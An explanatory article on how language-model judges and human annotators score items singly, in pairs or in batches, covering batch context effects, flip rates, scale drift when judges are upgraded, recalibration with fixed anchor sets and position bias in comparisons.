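# Scoring items one at a time, in pairs or in batches with language-model judges and human annotators

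## What is compared, and what counts as a consistent label

A language model that grades things is called a judge, and the things it grades are called items. An item might be a chatbot's response, a social media comment, a student's answer, or the transcript of an AI agent at work. People who do the same job are called annotators. Companies and researchers use the labels from judges and annotators to decide which comments to remove, to compare models, and to train new models on examples of better and worse responses. A judge can grade each item alone, compare two, or grade a whole batch in a single prompt. People usually choose between these methods based on cost, but the choice also changes the labels.

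One question in SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers to science questions, is how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The reference answer is that the optimum lies within the range. One student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which a human grader marked as correct. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, grade this answer. When it was the only answer in the prompt, the model graded it CORRECT with a probability of 0.97. When the model had to grade it together with 24 randomly chosen answers, the grade changed to PARTIAL, with a probability of 1.00. A second random batch gave PARTIAL again (0.85), and a third gave CORRECT (1.00).

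Renaming the answers' keys in the first batch or rewording the instruction left the grade at PARTIAL, but changing the other answers in the batch changed the grade. The error could not be detected from the probabilities, because the model was about as sure of the wrong grade as of the right one. A single answer is weak evidence, but with five open models of four to nine billion parameters, a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions on this task and on a second one, judging harm in social-media comments.

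### Four ways to ask for a label

In single-item scoring, often called pointwise scoring, each item gets its own fresh prompt. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set-up for high-school mathematics. The prompt contains the problem, a reference solution with a step-by-step marking scheme, and one student's work, and the judge returns a number with its reasoning. That number is an absolute score, a grade on a fixed scale that is meant to be comparable with grades from other prompts. Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold. In Xie and Alanwar's harm task, for example, comments received a level from 0 to 4, and level 2 or above counted as harmful.

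In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items in the prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The choice doesn't show how good either item is in absolute terms, so a terrible essay can win if the other is worse.

Batch scoring puts many items in one prompt and asks for a separate score for each. Xie and Alanwar's grading prompt is typical. It gives the three-level scale and a line of context, lists the answers under the keys c0, c1, etc., and requests a JSON object that maps each key to a digit. Listwise ranking uses nearly the same input, but the judge returns only an order. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, distinguish the two by what a user can do with the output. A user can apply a threshold to a batch of scores but not to a ranked list.

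| Protocol | The judge receives | The judge returns | Calls for n items | Calls for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item scoring | one item | a score or label | n | 100 |
| Pairwise comparison | two items | the better one, or a tie | n(n − 1)/2 for every pair; twice that in both orders | 4,950 or 9,900 |
| Batch scoring | k items | k scores or labels | n/k, rounded up | 4, with 25 per prompt |
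| Listwise ranking | k items | an order | 1 if all fit in one prompt; otherwise n/k or more | 1, or at least 5 with 20 per prompt |

The pairwise row is a worst case because it assumes that every item is compared with every other, which is only necessary for a full tournament. People building a preference dataset often already have two responses to each question, so they need only one call per pair, or two to guard against the judge's tendency to favour a position. In listwise ranking, separate lists can't be directly combined into one order, because first place in a weak group may be worse than fifth in a strong one. Ranking a long list therefore takes extra calls or a rule for merging.

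These protocols describe inputs and outputs, and different kinds of model can serve as the judge. A reward model, which scores responses so that another model can learn to produce better ones, usually scores items one at a time. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that its scores can also be compared to get preferences or sorted to get rankings.

### Three things called batching

"Batching" refers to several practices that affect the labels differently. In batch scoring, the items share one prompt. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers, recommends batch scoring when moderation does not need to happen in real time, but cautions that larger batches may slightly lower quality.

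Another practice is to give a judge many items one at a time in the same conversation, with its earlier verdicts still in view. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, studied this by giving twelve models the same items, either in a clean conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Later items can't influence a verdict in this setup because the judge hasn't seen them yet, whereas in batch scoring the shared prompt contains all the items before the judge gives its first verdict.

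A judge can also check one item against many criteria in a single call. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, call this variable stacking and distinguish it from item batching. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls if every text and variable has its own prompt. Stacking the four variables reduces this to 100,000 calls, and also batching the texts in groups of 25 reduces it to 4,000. With stacking alone, each call contains only one item, so other items cannot affect its labels, though the label on one criterion may still affect the label on the next.

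An API batch, by contrast, is a set of separate requests submitted together. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests at once, handles each independently, and charges half the usual price in exchange for a slower reply. A moderator who sends 100,000 comments this way, one per request, is still scoring items one at a time.

### How one item can affect another

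Nearly all current judges are decoder-only models: they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. For a batch of 25 items, with slots numbered from 0, the probability of a full set of verdicts is

$$p(y_0,\ldots,y_{24}\mid x)=\prod_{t=0}^{24}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_0,\ldots,y_{t-1}),$$

where x is the prompt with all 25 texts and y with the subscript t is the verdict on the item in slot t. Each factor on the right is the probability of one verdict, given all the texts and all the verdicts already written. By the time the model writes its twelfth verdict, it has processed the 24 other items and eleven verdicts of its own. Xie and Alanwar speak of a text channel and a verdict channel. The item in the first slot is exposed only to the text channel, since no verdicts precede its own.

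A grader is called separable if its verdict on an item is the same in every context. Context here means the item's position in the batch, which other items are in the batch, and the order of those other items. Batch scoring assumes separability, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Telling the model to grade items separately doesn't guarantee it either; the prompt that produced the PARTIAL grades said that "Each answer is graded on its own." Training may teach a model to ignore the other items to some degree, but how much has to be measured. Single-item scoring is separable because there are no other items to ignore.

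Pairwise comparison and listwise ranking are meant to judge each item relative to the others. A preference for response A over response B should therefore depend on what B is, but not on the order in which the two are presented.

### Measuring agreement

Correlation and AUROC can both compare a batched judge's output with human labels. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The flip rate needs no human labels because it compares two runs of the judge with each other. It is the share of items whose decision differs between the runs.

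The measures can give very different results. Suppose a judge scores five student answers from 1 to 5 in two different batches, and a score of 3 or more is a pass.

| Answer | Human grade | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 5 | 2 |
| B | correct | 4 | 4 |
| C | correct | 2 | 5 |
| D | wrong | 2 | 2 |
| E | wrong | 1 | 1 |

Both runs get four of the five decisions right, with an AUROC of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.72 with the human grades (counting correct as 1 and wrong as 0). A validation report would show the same three numbers for each. But answer A passes only in the first run and answer C only in the second, so the flip rate is 40%, and the two runs' scores have a correlation of only 0.17 with each other.

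If the two runs have error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, and both are wrong on a share $e_{AB}$ of the items, a yes-or-no decision flips on a share $e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$. In the example that is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.4. Only errors that the runs do not share produce flips. With the error rates of 20–38% that Xie and Alanwar measured, two equally accurate runs could differ on none of the decisions or on as many as 41–74% of them, depending on the model and task. In their experiments, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010, which would be too small to fail most validation checks.

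A low flip rate is no certificate of quality, though. A judge that passes everyone never flips.

### Four kinds of consistency

Claims that a judge is "consistent" or "reliable" can rest on quite different tests. The easiest is to send the same prompt again and see whether the answer changes. Some variation is deliberate, because most systems sample from the model's probabilities. But answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the load on the server. The hardware processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers. The resulting small differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. No information passes between customers' requests, so this variation is noise and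 not an effect of what the other requests contain.

Repetition noise is modest in recent judges and comes from a minority of items. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared the same pairs of responses ten times each, on 80 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76–82%, depending on which response came first.

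Consistency across contexts is the separability just described. It requires an item's label to stay the same when the instructions are fixed but the item's neighbours, their order or its slot change. A judge can give the same label every time it sees an identical prompt and still fail this test, as happened with the student's answer. Measures of ranking quality do not reveal the failure either. Frohmann and colleagues trained five scorers that were almost equal on a standard measure of ranking quality, but when they reordered the documents in the prompt, the sets passing a threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84. When an item's label does change with its context, the change alone does not show which label to believe. Xie and Alanwar say that even the label an item gets when graded alone has no special status.

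Labels can also be inconsistent between protocols. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a score-comparison inconsistency as a case where the scores of two responses imply one relation and a direct comparison gives another. Some of these inconsistencies come from coarse scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values when asked for scores from 0 to 100, so 67% of pairs tied. When asked to compare two responses directly, it nearly always named a winner, and those verdicts recovered real differences that the scores had hidden. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave the two sides scores that did not differ significantly overall, still picked winners when made to compare, and often changed the winner when the same question was repeated. A single comparison therefore can't show whether a winner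 between tied items reflects a real difference or noise.

Agreement with human labels is the test most users care about, and the other three cannot replace it. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine annotators and two small language-model judges score 300 responses from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three of its runs for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human score at 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, while the annotators' scores correlated with one another at 0.967. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Correlation does not measure this error, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

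Those judges are old and weak, but the gap remains with stronger ones. On the 224 student solutions of Mao and colleagues, none of four newer judges, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, matched the expert's exact score more than 38% of the time. A second human marker regraded 50 of the solutions and matched the expert's exact score on 82% of them.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested several statistics from psychology that might find such errors without human labels. One of them, a coefficient of internal consistency, was nearly the same for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts (0.5223) as for labels that were error-free by construction (0.5231), even though the judge had credited short answers constructed for the test with 10.4% of the checklist points they lacked. According to Zhu, repeated sampling with a single prompt measures only the noise in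 the model's output.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise separates a judge's intrinsic consistency from its alignment with people. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the two are less independent than this separation suggests, because both get worse when the items in a pair are close in quality. It also reports that these close pairs account for most of the inconsistency usually measured, but often matter least for recovering a ranking. Flips are therefore less worrying when the aim is to rank a handful of models than when each label decides something by itself, such as whether a comment stays up or a student passes.

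## Scoring one item at a time, and how the scale moves

A single-item prompt usually contains the item, a scale, an answer format and instructions on what to look for. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges rated chatbot responses for helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity. The versions of the prompt differed only at the end, which asked for ACCEPT or REJECT, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. These judges had to answer immediately, but many prompts, such as the one Mao and colleagues used for mathematics, ask for written reasoning first.

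### The written digit and the weighted mean

Just before a judge writes its score, it has a probability for every token that could come next, including each digit on the scale. Suppose it gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5, and 5 a probability of 0.3. At temperature 0 it writes 4. At temperature 1 it draws from these probabilities, so it writes 3 in a fifth of runs. A user who can see the probabilities can instead ignore the written digit and take a weighted mean:

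$$0.2\times 3+0.5\times 4+0.3\times 5=4.1$$

If a second item has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same scores, its mean is 3.9. The judge writes 4 for both items, but the first item has the higher mean. With a pass mark of 4, both items pass on the written digit but only the first passes on the mean, so a threshold tuned for one method may be wrong for the other.

G-Eval, a widely used framework for judging text, scores items this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula, which amounts to

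$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{s} s\,p(s)}{\sum_{s} p(s)},$$

where s runs over the allowed scores and p(s) is the probability of the token for s. The denominator is there because some of the probability goes to tokens that are not scores at all. The same method works on a scale from 0 to 100 if each number is a single token. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used it when GPT-4o graded how well responses matched human values. If GPT-4o put 60% of the probability on 30 and 40% on 40, for example, the score would be 34.

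Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the mean is better than the written digit on pairs of responses where people had already chosen the better one. They counted a tie as half right. Across GPT-4o and three small open models, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored single responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the digit raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. About 3.7 points of that gain came from breaking ties. The digits tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those, compared with 50% when a tie counts as half right.

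Computing a score from the model's probabilities helps less when the model reasons in writing first, because it then usually puts most of the probability on one digit. With reasoning, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. These judges are old, but Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores computed from the probabilities usually beat the single written score. Where a provider hides the probabilities, a user can approximate the mean by averaging many sampled scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) did this with 64 calls per solution, which is expensive.

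### What isolation guarantees

Because each prompt contains only one item, a user can score items in any order, add more later, or rerun one without affecting the other scores.

But the judge still has to decide what a 3 means. With no other items to compare, it relies on its training and the wording of the prompt. Small changes to either can move the score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen numerical scales, then converted every score to a 0–100 range. On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some of that difference is probably noise that would also appear if the same prompt were run twice.

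The effect depends on the task. Switching from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale moved 5% of scores by more than 10 points on a set of mathematics problems, where the judge can check an answer, but 24% on a test of following detailed instructions. An unusual scale can move many more scores. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of scores moved by more than 10 points, and on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. Rounding could cause large errors on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, since a judge that writes 7 for perfect work gives it the equivalent of only 80 out of 100.

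*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed with people most closely on a 0–5 scale and least closely on a 0–10 scale, although each judge's own scores agreed closely from one scale to another. Liu and colleagues found no range that worked best across judges and datasets. The safest course is to choose a scale, test it on the task, and then keep it fixed.

### Bunched scores and ties

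Judges also tend to use only a few of the levels on offer. If a judge gives one score to 20% of items, another to 50%, and a third to 30%, the probability that two random items tie is

$$0.2^2+0.5^2+0.3^2=0.38.$$

The inverse of the tie probability is the number of equally used levels that would produce the same share of ties. Here it is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The calculation is the same whether the scale had three levels or a hundred.

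Gondara and colleagues applied this measure to 15,406 responses, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B as judges. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values. DeepSeek put 99.6% of its scores on multiples of five, Qwen 95.9% and Nemotron 74.7%. The scale was equivalent to 7 to 10 equally used levels, compared with 3 to 4 for a scale from 1 to 5. The finer scale therefore had about twenty times as many possible values but gave only two or three times as many equally used levels.

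How scores bunch varies by model. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* had several judges score attempts at research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over the range, while Qwen3-235B-A22B scored nearly every attempt close to 10.

A tie is not always a mistake, because two items may really be equally good. Ties do the most harm when someone has to pick the best item. Gondara and colleagues had about four responses to each question, and with scores from 0 to 100 the top score was tied for 40–47% of the questions. With ACCEPT or REJECT it was tied for 77–78%, so the choice of a winner was mostly random. (For GPT-5, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports ties at the top in 99% of cases.)

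Some common statistics can obscure the effect of ties. Kendall's τ measures how well two orderings agree, and the version called τ-b partly adjusts for ties. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Plain τ, or τ-a, counts two of three pairs as correctly ordered and gives 0.67. τ-b gives 0.82, although anyone who wants the best item still has to choose between a and b at random. With GPT-4's ratings as the reference, ACCEPT or REJECT was DeepSeek's best format by τ-b, at 0.55 against 0.52 for the score from 0 to 100, but it was far behind that score by τ-a, at 0.22 against 0.38.

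### Judges differ in severity

The scale also depends on which model does the judging. Examiners have long known that two human markers can rank essays the same way while one gives much lower marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for this difference in twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Each model scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, three times. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an older collection.

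Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous judge on the Brazilian essays, scoring them 30 points above the human marks on a scale of 0 to 1000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below. Although the two models were 219 points apart, their correlations with the human marks were 0.50 and 0.53. The correlations for all twelve judges were between 0.47 and 0.56, and did not show how harsh each judge was.

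Two trained people marked the ASAP essays, and their average marks differed by at most 1% of the scale. The averages of the eleven language-model judges spanned 15–33% of it. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because eleven markers will usually span a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the averages was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the people.

The judges scored consistently across repeated runs. For nine of the twelve, one score per essay was enough to meet a standard reliability threshold, and the other three needed the average of two scores. As in Tiwari's study, consistency did not make them accurate. On three of the four ASAP essay sets, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical gap between the two human markers. Averaging more runs makes a harsh judge's scores more precise but does not correct their harshness.

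Sunkavalli also measured halo, the tendency for a marker's general impression of an essay to influence separate marks for grammar, argument and so on. The planned comparison suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared models on the Brazilian essays with people on the English ones. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, the result reversed, and no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human markers. Sunkavalli treats the question as open. In a separate test on six of the cheaper models, asking for each sub-score in its own call roughly halved the halo.

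### What happens when the judge is upgraded

Scale drift occurs when the same item gets a different absolute score because the judge, or its use of the scale, has changed. Language-model judges rarely stay the same for long because models go out of date quickly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4, one of Sunkavalli's judges, became unavailable partway through the study.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They used 348 machine-learning research proposals from an existing public collection based on conference submissions. Of these, 48 formed a test set, which included 12 sound proposals and 12 with known flaws, and the other 300 formed the main pool. They chose three pairs of open models, whose weights they could freeze, and registered their analysis before each stage. Every model scored each proposal in a fresh prompt.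 Zhang and Yang later added two pairs of commercial models.

The table combines their results with Sunkavalli's five version changes. A plus sign means the newer judge gave higher scores. Zhang and Yang's figures are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| Old judge → new judge | Study | Items | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | Sunkavalli | essays, 0–1000 | +45 points |
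| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | Sunkavalli | essays, 0–1000 | −133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | Sunkavalli | essays, 0–1000 | −19 points |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | Sunkavalli | essays, 0–1000 | +125 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | Sunkavalli | essays, 0–1000 | −71 points |
| Qwen 3.5 27B → 3.6 27B | Zhang and Yang | proposals | +0.33 SD |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | Zhang and Yang | proposals | −0.11 SD (could be zero) |
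| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Zhang and Yang | proposals | +0.45 SD |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Zhang and Yang | proposals | −0.73 SD |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | Zhang and Yang | proposals (test set only) | +0.42 SD |

Five of the ten changes raised the average and five lowered it. The direction can reverse even within one model family, as it did for Claude Sonnet. Sunkavalli used a single hosting platform for all the models, so some of those shifts may come from the serving software. Zhang and Yang's first three pairs do not have this problem.

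The gap between the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma does not seem to arise because the newer models know more about the subject. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same list of facts about each proposal, the gap barely changed, and lists of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. Zhang and Yang deliberately left criticism out of the facts, so expert commentary might still help.

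The averages also hide the worst failure. Mistral-Small 3.2, which Zhang and Yang added to test whether their findings would replicate in a third model family, gave 93% of the proposals in the pool exactly the same score. By the tie formula, about 86% of pairs should then be tied, which matches the measured rate. If these scores were used to pick the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection would differ from the old judge's, compared with an average of 70% for two random selections of that size. The new judge's selection was close to random because tied proposals would fill more than three quarters of the places even if every other proposal had scored higher.

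The upgrade accounts for only part of the 59%. Even without an upgrade, 38% of the top group changed when Mistral-Small 3.1 scored the pool a second time. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new version added about 14 percentage points to the turnover from repeated scoring alone. Their estimates for Qwen and Gemma were 12 and 35 points, respectively.

Mistral-Small 3.2 could still tell the proposals apart. It wrote a different justification for each one, and when it had to list defects instead of giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, which the old version did not. It failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt brought back some of the spread in scores, but the spread remained at least 42% below the old version's. Raising the temperature to 1 did not help, which suggests the model put nearly all its probability on one score. If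 so, a weighted mean would not have restored the ranking either. On a set of 48 code reviews, the same model worked normally, except that it gave much higher scores than the old version.

### What recalibration can repair

A formula that converts one judge's scores into the other's can correct drift, depending on how the scale has moved. The example below shows four made-up proposals scored by an old judge and three possible replacements.

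| Proposal | Old judge | Shifted | Reordered | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Subtracting 1 from the shifted scores recovers the old ones exactly. With the reordered scores, any correction that preserves the new judge's order leaves A above B, although the old judge put B above A. The collapsed scores are all 7, so any formula applied to them gives all four proposals the same number. Turning every 7 into 5.75 would match the old average but wouldn't show which proposal was best. Finding that out requires judging the proposals again, with a different judge or a different prompt.

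Zhang and Yang express the three cases in one equation. A judge of version v gives item x the score

$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v\cdot z(x)+b_v\big),$$

where z(x) is a list of the item's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight the judge puts on each quality, b is an offset, and g converts the total into a score. A change in b shifts every item, a change in the relative weights reorders them, and a g that has gone flat collapses them. The qualities are hidden, so the equation only helps to classify failures. It can't show which weight changed.

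Real upgrades are less clear-cut than the table. Qwen's scores mostly shifted. When Zhang and Yang fitted a correction on 40 or more proposals from the pool, it typically removed over three quarters of the difference in averages, but even a correction fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals. Gemma's upgrade reordered the proposals. The new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the old version did, so its average hardly moved.

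With an acceptance threshold of 6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 33% of the proposals. Recalibrating the scores with a correction fitted on the 48 test proposals reduced this to 19%. The correction could not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because it kept them in the same order.

### Re-scoring a fixed set

All of these checks need a fixed set of items, which papers usually call anchors. The items ideally have human labels, and every new judge scores them before it scores anything else. The user also needs to save the old judge's scores on the set, because that judge may not be available later.

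Small sets of essays can be useful. When Sunkavalli re-scored 20 essays with both versions, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. A set of 100 human-marked essays was also enough to remove the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, to within about 13 points in 95% of trials.

Correcting each judge's average with 100 marked essays reduced the typical error on an essay only from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite had wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the students would still have got the wrong result.

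Zhang and Yang use their fixed set to decide what to do with a new judge. If more than half of its scores are identical, or if it barely separates sound items from flawed ones, they would not use it. If the old and new judges' rankings differ more than either judge's ranking changes on a repeat, they would re-score everything or keep the old judge. If only the decisions near the threshold change, in more than 10% of cases, they would recalibrate. They chose these cut-offs after seeing most of their data, so the two later commercial pairs are the only independent test. The rule gave a sensible diagnosis for both.

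When a company uses a judge to monitor a product such as a chatbot, a fixed set can also show whether scores are falling because the chatbot has got worse or because the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes items from a fixed, human-labelled set into the stream that the judge is scoring. Changes to the chatbot cannot affect these items, since they were written before monitoring began. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

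The hard part is knowing when the gap has moved by more than chance, if someone checks after every score. Repeating an ordinary significance test each time gives constant false alarms. In Li's simulations it raised one in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each re-scored item it multiplies the stake by

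$$1+\lambda\,(q_0-g),$$

where g is the new gap, q₀ is the average gap at the start (both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier gaps. The stake grows if the judge has become stricter, and a second bet with the sign reversed covers the case where it has become more lenient. As long as the judge stays the same, the factor averages 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five grading criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often anyone looks.

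A separate monitor watches the chatbot's scores. Li blames the judge if the fixed set raises an alarm first, or within a preset number of items after the chatbot's alarm, and otherwise blames the chatbot. Li tried this on chatbot responses and summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised most scores slightly, by up to 7% of the scale. With 200 fixed items, one of which was re-scored at every fifth position, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot responses and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries.

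That change mostly raised the scores, so it could not have caused a false alarm about the chatbot. Giving the same judge a stricter prompt was a harder test. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as a cause in 110 of 120 streams of responses and in all 120 streams of summaries. Half of these streams also contained a real decline in the product. When both problems occur, the method reports only the one with the judge, on the grounds that an alarm about the product shouldn't be trusted until the judge is fixed.

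A fixed set that is too small can lead to the wrong diagnosis. With 50 items, re-scored at every twentieth position, an artificial drop in the judge's scores set off the chatbot's alarm long before the fixed set provided enough evidence to detect the change in the judge. Li's method then attributed the drop to the chatbot in 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed.

Larger sets also have limits. Their items may not resemble the ones that matter. Zhang and Yang's test set overstated Gemma's shift (0.30 SD against 0.11 in the pool) and understated GPT-5.5's (0.45 against 0.73), and a set of code reviews would not have shown Mistral's collapse on proposals. Human labels become outdated when people's standards change. Li's bets pool all topics, so they are slow to detect a judge that has changed on only one. They also follow the average gap, which would not change if a judge started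 giving every item the average score, so a check on averages also needs a check on ties.

### Do comparisons escape drift?

If a new judge scores every response half a point higher than the old one, it will still prefer the same response in every pair. This is a good argument for pairwise comparison, but it covers only the shifted judge in the table above. A judge that gives more weight to accuracy and less to style will prefer a different response in some pairs, even though pairwise comparison uses no scale.

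*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared different judges on the same datasets, three of which consisted of pairs with known human preferences. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on the hardest set from 46% to 62%, so many verdicts must have changed. Between successive releases of another model, from MiniMax M2 to M2.7, accuracy on the pairs changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

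Two equally accurate judges can still disagree with each other, as can two runs of the same judge. MiniMax-M2.7 agreed with the human preference on 85.7% of the pairs in one dataset, so a second judge with the same accuracy could differ from it on up to 28.6% of them.

A new judge can also have a different position bias. Gondara and colleagues measured this bias on a scale from −2 to +2 by showing the same pairs in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B leaned towards the second response by 0.33, and Nemotron leaned towards the first by 0.89. When both responses were identical, Nemotron called a tie only 42% of the time. If a team always showed its pairs in one order and replaced DeepSeek with Nemotron, many of its preferences would reverse for reasons unrelated to the responses. To find out how many, the team would need to run both judges on a fixed set of pairs in both orders and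 count the winners that changed.

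## Comparing two items

A comparison prompt looks like a single-item prompt with a second response added. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the judge an instruction and two responses labelled A and B, and asked it to answer A or B for the better response, or C for a tie. They also told the judge to ignore the length and order of the responses. Order often affects the judgment anyway, so they ran every comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time.

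### Combining the two verdicts

The judge compares responses X and Y twice, with the order swapped, and answers A for the first response shown or B for the second. If it answers A when X is first and B when Y is first, it has picked X both times, so X wins. If it answers A both times, it has picked each response once, and the usual rule records a tie. *TrustJudge* uses this rule as its baseline.

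The rule ignores how sure the judge was. A user who can see the judge's probabilities can add them up over the two orders instead:

| | X wins | Tie | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Y shown first | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Here the judge would write X in one call and Y in the other, which the usual rule counts as a tie. But X has the higher sum, because the judge was fairly sure of X when X came first and only slightly preferred Y when Y came first.

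The usual rule records a tie both when the judge calls the responses equal in both orders and when its verdicts in the two orders conflict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts the two cases separately. When they are merged, a tie doesn't show whether the responses were evenly matched or the judge was biased.

### From verdicts to a ranking

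The Bradley-Terry model turns a pile of verdicts into a ranking. It gives each item i a strength θ, and the probability that item i beats item j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

With a gap of 0, each item wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Gaps add up, so if X is 1 above Y and Y is 1 above Z, X is 2 above Z and should beat it 88% of the time.

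Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If X beats Y in 73 of 100 comparisons and there is no other data, the best-fitting gap between their strengths is ln(73/27), or about 1. Adding 10 to every strength would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the strengths can't show whether any item is good. Developers use the same formula to train reward models on preferences.

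Comparing every pair among 8 responses takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while scoring the responses one at a time takes 8. A sample of the pairs is enough if it links all the responses, directly or through other responses, but the estimates are then less precise.

### Position bias and chance

Position bias, the tendency to favour one place in the prompt, is easy to confuse with randomness, since either can change a verdict when the responses swap places. A judge that always picks the first response changes its verdict every time the order is swapped, and a judge that picks at random does so half the time. Repeating each order several times distinguishes the two judges, because the biased one always gives the same verdict for the same order.

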